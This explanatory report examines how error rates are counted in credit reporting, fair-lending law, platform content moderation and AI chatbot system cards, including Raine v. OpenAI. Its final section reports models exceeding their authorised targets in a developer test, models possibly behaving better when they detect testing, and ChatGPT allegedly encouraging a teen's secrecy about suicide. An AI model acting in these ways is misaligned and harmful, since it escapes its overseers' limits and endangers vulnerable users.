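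Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters in the first seven months of 2011. In 2017, a jury found that TransUnion had wilfully broken the act by using unreasonable procedures, leaving the alerts out of the reports it sent to consumers, and failing to tell them their rights. It awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, about $60 million in all. The appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million but upheld damages for everyone in the class.

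The Supreme Court disagreed in June 2021, by five votes to four. During those months, TransUnion had sent potential lenders reports with the alert for only 1,853 of the 8,185 people. According to Midpage's summary of the ruling, those 1,853 had suffered harm similar to defamation and could claim damages over accuracy. The other 6,332 could not, because a false alert that nobody outside the company had seen was not a concrete injury. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared an unseen alert to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. Only Ramirez had shown that TransUnion's confusing letters harmed him.

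Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that it was not speculative to expect a company that sells credit reports to sell one. Lenders had received the reports of 23% of the group in seven months. Her argument is strong as a prediction, but the majority held that a risk of future harm is not enough for damages. Such a risk might support a court order to correct the files. At the reduced award of $4,921 each, paying only the 1,853 people whose reports went to lenders would cost TransUnion about $9 million, although that amount covered all three violations. The ruling limits only federal courts, so some of the others might still be able to sue in state courts.

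State governments had meanwhile changed the bureaus' procedures without a trial. In 2015, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion settled with New York's attorney general and then with those of 31 other states. They agreed to have trained staff review the documents consumers send with certain disputes, and to wait 180 days before reporting a medical debt, to give insurers time to pay. As part of the reforms, the bureaus also stopped listing a court judgment or tax lien unless the record included a name, an address, and a Social Security number or birth date.

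Many court records lacked those details. When the new standard took effect in July 2017, almost all civil judgments and about half of tax liens disappeared from credit reports. The bureaus had accepted more false negatives (many genuine debts that lenders could no longer see) in exchange for fewer false positives (records attached to the wrong people).

### When is a score wrong?

Comparing birth dates would have proved that Ramirez was not on the list. Someone with a low credit score usually can't prove that the score is wrong, because it is a prediction. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose score implies more than a 10% chance of default, and 1,000 applicants have scores that imply 12%. If the scores are accurate, 880 of those applicants would have repaid. None of the 880 could show that her score was wrong, because it implies that 88% of such applicants would repay. The lender never learns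 which applicants would have repaid, because it did not lend to any of them.

An applicant can challenge a false entry in a credit file, but errors in the score itself show up only across groups of people. If a score implies a default rate above 5%, but just 5% of people with that score default after getting loans, the score is too harsh. A score may also be less informative about some people than others. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predicted default less accurately for low-income and minority mortgage applicants, largely because their credit files contained less information.

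Disparate impact is unequal harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The law can treat a pattern of refusals as a breach on this basis, even if nobody can prove that any one of them was wrong. Suppose a car lender requires five years of credit history and refuses 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. A court first asks whether the requirement causes the gap. It then asks whether the requirement serves a legitimate business need, which here is to predict who will repay. Even if it does, the lender is liable if another method would meet that need as well with less unequal results. If counting rent payments would cut the refusal rates to 25% and 18% without increasing defaults, the lender should have counted them. The alternative method is much like the alternative design in a product liability case.

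Under this test, the refused applicants use defect framing, but they need rates to make their case.

### The end of the effects test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, age and several other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the act, recognised disparate-impact claims under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the test with effect from 21 July 2026, and the rules now state that the act does not provide for it. A lender still breaks the law if it intentionally uses a neutral-looking requirement as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

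The CFPB's main argument is that the credit act covers only intentional discrimination, because it forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic. The employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims also mention effects, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect". The CFPB also fears that the effects test pushes lenders to consider race when designing policies, so that their figures look balanced, and discourages them from trying cheaper or better methods whose effects on each group they can't predict.

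Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. A 1976 Senate report said courts applying the credit act could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. It also argues that automated models can repeat past discrimination built into their data, which a test of intent would often miss because a lender can buy such a model without knowing what it does.

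The text gives the CFPB a serious argument, but not a conclusive one. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB answers that a neighbouring section does mention them, while the credit act never does. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit, and Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes the appeals courts as unsettled on it. Since a 2024 ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a borrower can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's view.

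Neither side has much evidence about the consequences. According to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the CFPB expects lower costs for lenders but had no data to quantify the savings, and it accepts that some consumers may face greater barriers to credit. Two of the plaintiffs in the Alliance's case, consultancies that test lending models for bias, say they have lost work because lenders are cutting back on such tests. They have a financial interest in the outcome, but less testing would also mean that fewer lenders know whether their models treat groups unequally.

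The Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The rule remains in force while both cases continue.

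The change most affects credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages and other loans secured on a home, although the federal housing department proposed in January to repeal its regulation on such claims. State laws fill part of the remaining gap. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by a consumer group that opposes the change, lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws.

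New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers lending, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule on 3 September 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association says a claimant could rely on national or census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and would not have to show that a gap between groups was large or statistically significant. It argues that the surest way for lenders to protect themselves would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids.

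If the association describes the rule correctly, its statistical objection is a good one. Suppose a lender has 50 applicants from each of two groups, and every applicant has a 30% chance of being refused. The two groups' refusal rates would still differ by ten percentage points or more about a third of the time. That is a reason to require enough data before a gap counts as evidence, but not to ignore a gap that persists over 50,000 applicants.

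### A right to an explanation in Europe

European Union law takes an approach that does not depend on comparing groups. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

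The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it calculated her score, and the company withheld the details as a trade secret. Credit bureaus had argued that the EU's rules on automated decisions did not apply to them because they only calculated scores and the banks made the decisions. The court rejected that argument because it would have left applicants unable to get an explanation from anyone. The lender would not know how the score worked, and the bureau would have no duty to explain it.

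In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear and concise account of how the bureau had used her personal data to reach the result. Telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. If the bureau claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

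Neither ruling sets an accuracy standard, and a bureau could clearly explain a score that predicts badly. But an applicant who learns that an old address lowered her score can check whether she ever lived there and object if she thinks the factor is irrelevant. American applicants have a more limited version of this right. A lender that refuses an applicant must give its main reasons or tell her that she can request them, and the 2026 changes did not change that requirement, according to the NCLC. The EU's latest consumer credit directive, which national laws were due to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether an applicant can repay, she can ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision.

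## How are mistakes counted in automated content moderation?

Content moderation is how social media platforms enforce their rules, by removing posts, showing them to fewer people or suspending accounts. The largest platforms rely heavily on software for it. A false positive is a wrongly removed post, and a false negative is a rule-breaking post that stays up. A credit file is wrong if it doesn't match what a person has borrowed and repaid, but it is harder to say when a post was wrongly removed, because the platform writes the rules and also decides whether the post broke them.

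### Choosing between kinds of mistake

In March 2020, Facebook banned adverts for medical face masks to stop people exploiting the pandemic. Its software then obstructed volunteers who were sewing masks for medical staff, while some scammers' adverts kept running. In *Governing Online Speech*, the legal scholar Douek (2021) treats the episode as typical. Platforms handle so many posts that they will misapply any rule some of the time, so whoever writes a rule also chooses how many mistakes, and which kinds, to accept. A platform might accept ten wrong removals to catch one video of child abuse, but not to catch one insult. Douek thinks the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. She wants platforms to be much more candid about their error rates, so that they can write rules that account for the limits of enforcement.

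Douek contrasts this with an older approach, influenced by American constitutional law, that concentrated on the author's right to publish each post. Early in the pandemic, platforms cracked down on false health information even though they expected to make more mistakes than usual, because they judged that doing nothing would be worse. Douek describes mistakes in terms of error rates, but she does not offer this as an excuse. In her view, a platform that weighs speech against safety has to explain its reasoning, and needs stronger reasons the more speech it restricts.

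Douek went further in a 2022 article, "Content Moderation as Systems Thinking", calling the usual focus on individual posts misguided. Klonick replied in 2023, in "Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men", that scholars had been describing moderation as a system for years, and that individual decisions are essential parts of that system. She also feared that presenting the two approaches as alternatives would threaten the procedural protections that campaigners had won for users.

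Klonick's point about the parts of a system also applies to error rates, because calculating one requires judging individual posts. The person who posted may also know something the reviewer doesn't, such as that a photograph shows a medical examination. A low average error rate doesn't help a volunteer whose advert Facebook blocked, just as it didn't help the cleaner who lost her benefits.

### Meta's reason for removing less

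Operators usually quote an error rate to defend a system, but in January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cited one as a reason to moderate less. It had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Meta said it would keep searching for illegal and very serious material but rely more on user reports for lesser violations.

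EFF (2025), an American digital rights group that often criticises platforms, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused mistakes. It cited reports that some of these "mistakes" had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped Meta would relax its rules for everyone, not only for contentious American politics.

Meta then switched off some of the automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the confidence others needed to remove a post, and sometimes required several reviews. It had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), and cut them by more than 75% by the summer, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

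Worldwide figures followed in December, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta summarised this as about one wrong removal in ten, and as fewer than one per 1,000 pieces of content produced. The per-1,000 rate follows from the first because Meta removed less than 1% of all content, and a tenth of 1% is one in 1,000, so a platform can always lower this rate by removing less.

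Neither figure shows how many people were affected. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter, a combined total of over 570,000 a day.

The latest figures, from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), are similar, with precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. A bug in late 2025 more than doubled false positives for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a "very brief period", but the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady. A quarterly average can easily hide a short-lived systematic fault like this.

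To estimate precision, Meta has people check a sample of removed posts against its rules. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two reviewers may label the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. This method is much better than counting complaints, but it tests only whether Meta followed its own rules, so a removal under a bad rule counts as correct.

### Fewer mistakes from fewer removals

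The number of mistakes depends on two things:

mistakes = removals × (1 − precision).

Suppose people publish 200 posts that break a platform's rules. At first the platform removes 100 posts, 15 of them wrongly. It then becomes more cautious and removes 20, 2 of them wrongly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 100 | 20 |
| Removed wrongly | 15 | 2 |
| Precision | 85% | 90% |
| Removed correctly | 85 | 18 |
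| Rule-breaking posts left up | 115 | 182 |

Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, 15 of them by mistake, and later removes only 20, two of them by mistake. It can truthfully announce that it has cut mistakes by 87%, although its precision, the share of removals that are correct, has risen only from 85% to 90%. Most of the drop comes from removing fewer posts. With 20 removals at the old precision, the platform would have made three mistakes, whereas with 100 removals at the new precision it would have made ten. The platform now makes 13 fewer wrong removals, but 67 more rule-breaking posts stay up. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether those posts are, for example, mild insults or death threats.

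The same arithmetic limits how much of Meta's improvement could have come from better judgement. If 20% of removals were wrong at the end of 2024 and 10% were wrong in late 2025, greater precision alone would have halved the mistakes. To cut them by 75%, Meta would also have had to halve its removals. If only 10% were wrong at the start, nearly all of the fall would have come from removing less content. The comparison is rough because the 75% figure covers the United States, while the later precision figures cover the whole world. American precision may have improved more than the global average.

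Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in early 2025, down from 730 million the quarter before, and acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. SMEX, a digital rights group, called the fall in mistakes a by-product of looking for fewer violations, and Social Media Today, a trade publication, made the same point about the third-quarter figures. Meta accepts the general principle. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that mistakes will rise if the company removes more content, even if precision stays the same. The critics' explanation is incomplete, though, because turning off the least accurate systems should improve precision as well as reduce removals.

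Spam also complicates the overall precision figure. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 10 million violent posts with 60% precision, its overall precision would be 94%, even though four in ten removals for violence were wrong. Meta avoids part of this problem by estimating mistakes separately for each type of violation before adding them up, but a single percentage for all of Facebook still mostly reflects the precision of spam removals.

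A count of mistakes also gives every wrong removal the same weight, although losing a campaign page shortly before an election can do far more damage than losing a comment about football. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that in autumn 2026 Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's President Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida. Each time, Meta blamed errors in its systems.

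### Estimating what stays up

For years, platforms publicised the share of removed content that their software had found before any user complained. Facebook's figure for hate speech had passed 97% by 2021. A platform that removed 97 posts found by its software and three reported by users would score 97%, even if it left up 1,000 others that broke its rules. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this measure did not show what the company had missed, and said prevalence was its most important measure.

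Prevalence is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Reviewers label a sample of views, so a post that a million people see is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post that one person sees. The false omission rate would count both posts equally. Prevalence also includes views that posts received before the platform removed them.

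Suppose reviewers label a million randomly chosen views and find that 650 were of bullying content. The estimated prevalence is 0.065%, and the true figure is probably between 0.06% and 0.07%. Because violations are so rare, a precise estimate requires a lot of labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it. In this general kind of sampling, a platform can make suspicious posts ten times as likely to be sampled, as long as it then gives each one a tenth of the weight in the estimate.

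At Meta, the prevalence of most types of violation stayed about the same after January 2025, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed this partly to people sharing more of it and partly to its own work to reduce mistakes. Prevalence rose again the next quarter, which Meta attributed to the same work. So by Meta's own account, reducing false positives led to some additional false negatives.

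By the second quarter of 2026, the figure had reached 0.20–0.21%, or about one view in 500. That is roughly three times the level at the end of 2024, but the two numbers are not strictly comparable because in the third quarter of 2025 Meta changed how it trained and organised the reviewers who label its samples. Meta said this change largely explained that quarter's increases, and it blamed the 2026 increase on "real world events". It also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026. If similar models decide what to remove and what counts as a violation, violating posts that both miss will not appear in either figure.

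A better classifier can reduce both missed violations and wrong removals, whereas a higher threshold reduces wrong removals but misses more violations. Over the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to language models that caught posts its older systems had missed. Meta's overall precision was about 91% at the end of that period, so the improvement does not seem to have required many more wrong removals.

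Meta measures prevalence, like precision, against its own rules, which is a weakness of both measures. In January 2025 it relaxed those rules, including those on hateful speech. SMEX objected that posts the company used to count as violations could therefore disappear from the figures while remaining on the platform. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. That could be true even if prevalence by Meta's definition had barely changed. To separate a change in behaviour from a change in the rules, Meta would have to label a recent sample under both the old and new rules.

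### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of the automated tools they use in moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break the accuracy figures down by language. The law sets no maximum error rate.

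Davy argues in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that the DSA mostly requires the wrong numbers. Counts of removals and appeals show how much a platform moderates, but someone has to judge a sample of posts to find out how well it does so. Davy, an Oxford Internet Institute researcher who previously worked on user safety at the design company Canva, wants platforms to publish prevalence, precision and recall (another name for sensitivity, here the share of rule-breaking content caught). He considers the accuracy indicators that platforms had published under Article 15 "essentially meaningless".

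His criticism has since lost some of its force. Meta now publishes its precision, and new EU reporting templates require accuracy, precision and recall for automated moderation. Platforms had to publish their first reports in the new format by late February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the reports of eight large platforms for the second half of 2025. Five of them gave these overall figures:

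| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding adverts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's row shows why precision means little without recall. When its automated tools flagged content, they were right 96% of the time, but they missed nearly half of what they should have caught. A platform could achieve perfect precision by removing only the ten most blatant posts of the year. Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% only because rule-breaking content is so rare.

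If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of content, about 10,800 of every million items broke the rules and the tools caught 16 of them. But YouTube also reported taking nearly 30 million moderation actions on its own initiative in those six months, so the recall figure may reflect how the company defined its terms more than how well its software works.

Concluding from the table that X moderates better than Facebook would be just as risky. To calculate recall, a platform has to search for violations that its tools missed, and one that searches harder will find more and report a lower figure. The platforms also reported their figures differently. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, while X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest provided no breakdown. Even for one company, precision depends on which decisions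 are counted. The 96% is for Facebook's automated tools under the EU's rules, while Meta's worldwide figure of just over 90% also includes decisions by human reviewers.

Outsiders should be able to check the reports against a public EU database, to which platforms must send a record of each moderation decision. The eight platforms sent 630 million records in the same six months. But the two sources often do not match. The database contained only about 170,000 of the nearly 30 million actions that YouTube reported. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many decisions software and people had each made, which they would need to know to compare their mistakes.

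### Reasons, appeals and outside reviewers

Under the DSA, a platform that restricts a post or an account must also give the user its reasons and let her complain free of charge. It may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. If she is still dissatisfied, she can go to court or to an independent dispute body such as Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, but the platform does not have to accept the dispute body's decision.

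People disagree about how well the internal appeals work. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake in July 2026, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. For users in the EU, an appeal that no person supervised would break the DSA.

In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

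The Commission presents the reversals as a success for users' rights, but a critic could present them as 50 million admitted mistakes. As with the insurance denials, neither the 30% nor the 52% is an estimate of how often the original decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 removals and 100 are wrong. If half of the wrongly treated authors appeal, and so do a tenth of the others, there will be 50 justified appeals and 90 unjustified ones. A platform that decides every appeal correctly will then reverse about 36% of them, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. The reversal rate can also understate the error rate if wrongly treated authors, like some very sick patients, don't manage to appeal.

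Disputes taken to outside bodies are an even more selective group. The people who bring them must know these bodies exist and care enough to continue, and many have already lost an appeal to the platform. By then the platform may have corrected its obvious mistakes, leaving the harder cases. Because these factors affect the figures in different directions, the gap between 52% and 30% does not show that platforms wrongly reject appeals.

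A change in the number of successful appeals can still be a useful warning. In late 2024, Meta's enforcement actions over nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in one quarter to 66.6 million. Davy found that successful appeals more than doubled while the total number of appeals stayed level. Since users were not appealing more overall, the most likely explanation is that Meta was removing more posts that broke no rules. Meta later estimated that one or two in ten of its removals that quarter may have been wrong. The individual complaints pointed to a fault in the system, which is consistent with Klonick's argument.

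Appeals are a much weaker check on false negatives. Someone who reports a post as illegal can challenge a decision to leave it up, but if nobody reports the post, there is no decision to appeal.

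## How do AI developers describe the failures of their own chatbots?

Chatbot developers have to answer for text that their own products generate, unlike social media platforms, which judge text written by their users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a system card with each major model, describing how the company tested the model and what it found. Anthropic and Google publish similar documents. In these documents, the developers report most failures as percentages, which depend heavily on what they counted and which prompts they chose.

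### Failure rates in system cards

OpenAI reported that 0.8% of factual claims by its GPT-5.2 Thinking model, released in December 2025, were wrong and that 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error, according to AIgazine's summary of the model's system card. Another AI model with web access graded responses to prompts meant to resemble real conversations. The second figure is higher because one response makes many claims, and it is the one that someone relying on a whole response needs. If errors were independent, a response with seven or eight claims would have about a 5.8% chance of containing a wrong one.

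OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products each week. If each of them received one response a week like those in the test, and 5.8% of those responses still contained a major error, about 70 million people a week would receive a response with a major error. The true number could be very different, because newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and many people ask for things other than facts.

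Developers sometimes report how much a model has improved without giving its error rate. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in May 2026, it reported 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*. That could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Testing on conversations where an older model made errors can overstate the improvement, because a new model that made as many errors overall, but in different conversations, would still do better on these.

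Newer cards also include counts of actions a model took without permission. OpenAI built one test for this after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said the incident led it to pause some of its training for two weeks and strengthen its isolation and monitoring. The test measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it was authorised to work on. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the public version, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time.

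A model with a 0% failure rate in a test may still fail in use. If it passes all of 300 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, agents attempting ten million such tasks would fail at about 100,000 of them. Real tasks may also differ from the test, and a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

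Developers test for harmful replies with unusually difficult prompts. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used challenging requests from real conversations and from people trying to provoke a bad response, so a failure rate on those prompts would probably be higher than in ordinary use. Outsiders need a full description of the tests to interpret the results, but Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in the GPT-6 Astra card how it ran its evaluations.

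### Why chatbots make things up

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI, offered a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They start with a simpler task, in which a model has to sort true statements from false ones in an equal mixture. Writing a true answer is at least as hard as recognising one, so a model that sorts badly will also write badly. Leaving out some correction terms, their result is

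share of false answers ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly.

A model with no information about someone's birthday can only classify possible dates as right or wrong at random, so it misclassifies half of them. The formula then puts its error rate close to 100%, which makes sense because a random guess at a birthday is wrong 364 times in 365.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training, even if the data contain no mistakes. The researchers asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

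Developers train models further after that stage, which could teach them to admit ignorance. The paper argues that the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only help. OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5 Thinking mini | o4-mini |
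|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

On the usual scoring, o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini −51 per 100 questions and the other model −4. The researchers propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and basing the penalty on that threshold. A test should deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each mistake to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. For 75% confidence the deduction is three points, because a model that is right three times in four then gains three points and loses three.

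There is a good argument for tolerating errors in a model that must always answer, but ChatGPT doesn't have to answer every question. OpenAI wrote that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline when it is unsure. How often ChatGPT declines is therefore partly a design choice. An injured person's lawyer could present a more cautious version as the reasonable alternative design that American product liability law often requires plaintiffs to show.

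GPT-5 Thinking mini declined to answer more than half the questions, and users may prefer a competitor that guesses. Better scoring would not remove every false statement, because a model has to estimate its own uncertainty well to decline at the right times. The paper also traces some errors to false training data and to problems that are too hard to compute.

### A million people in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that this was 1.2 million of roughly 800 million weekly users. The same share of 1.2 billion users would be 1.8 million.

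The 0.15% figure is a base rate for what people tell ChatGPT. It does not measure how often ChatGPT responds badly or show that the product made anyone suicidal. About one in 20 American adults reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year.

OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count and that its estimates could change significantly. To detect a useful share of the real cases, it has to accept some false positives, and because the real cases are so rare, most of its flags could be wrong, as with the benefits program. A mistaken flag does little harm if ChatGPT only mentions a helpline, but more if OpenAI alerts a teenager's parents, as it now can.

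OpenAI measured separately how well ChatGPT responds. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders judged that the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI said these results do not represent ordinary use, so the remaining 9% cannot be applied to the 1.2 million. Clinicians who compared 630 responses found 52% fewer undesired ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Across the mental health topics, though, the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time.

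OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in responses that did not fully meet its standard in real conversations, but did not give the level before or after. If each of the 1.2 million people received one relevant response a week, and 10% of those responses had previously fallen short, 42,000 a week would still fall short. If 1% had previously fallen short, 4,200 would.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork the previous September and later confided in it about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see that he was in danger, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a suicide note. It calls his death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable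 result of design choices.

The Raines' claims include strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. The Raines allege that OpenAI made GPT-4o remember personal details, imitate human empathy and agree with users to keep them engaged. Earlier versions had refused outright to discuss self-harm. Five days before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI allegedly replaced that rule with instructions to let users feel heard and never to leave the conversation, while also telling the model not to encourage self-harm.

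So the family can point to a safer design that they say OpenAI had already used. A court may also have to consider that design's drawbacks, because a flat refusal could turn away someone who has told nobody else. In *Raine*, the family also relies on the consumer expectations test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains.

According to the lawsuit, as reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), OpenAI's detection system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. It also allegedly scored the last image he sent at 0% for self-harm risk (Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025) covers the original complaint). That score would be a false negative that a lower threshold could not have caught. But if the 377 flags were correct, a more accurate detector would not have changed them,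 and the family's complaint is that OpenAI knew and did not step in.

OpenAI argued in court that a full reading of a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT shows that the chatbot did not cause his death, rather than that it rarely fails (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed the teenager, Adam, to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed any harm partly on his "misuse" of the product and cited terms of use that prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

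OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. The wider record matters for causation, but 100 referrals to help would not settle the case if other responses in the same conversations made the user's death more likely.

OpenAI had conceded more outside court, writing in a post about helping people in crisis that its safeguards broke down in long conversations and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. This weakening over long conversations is a systematic fault, and it most affects the people who talk to ChatGPT for longest. According to the company's October figures, its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations.

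### Where the cases stand

In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

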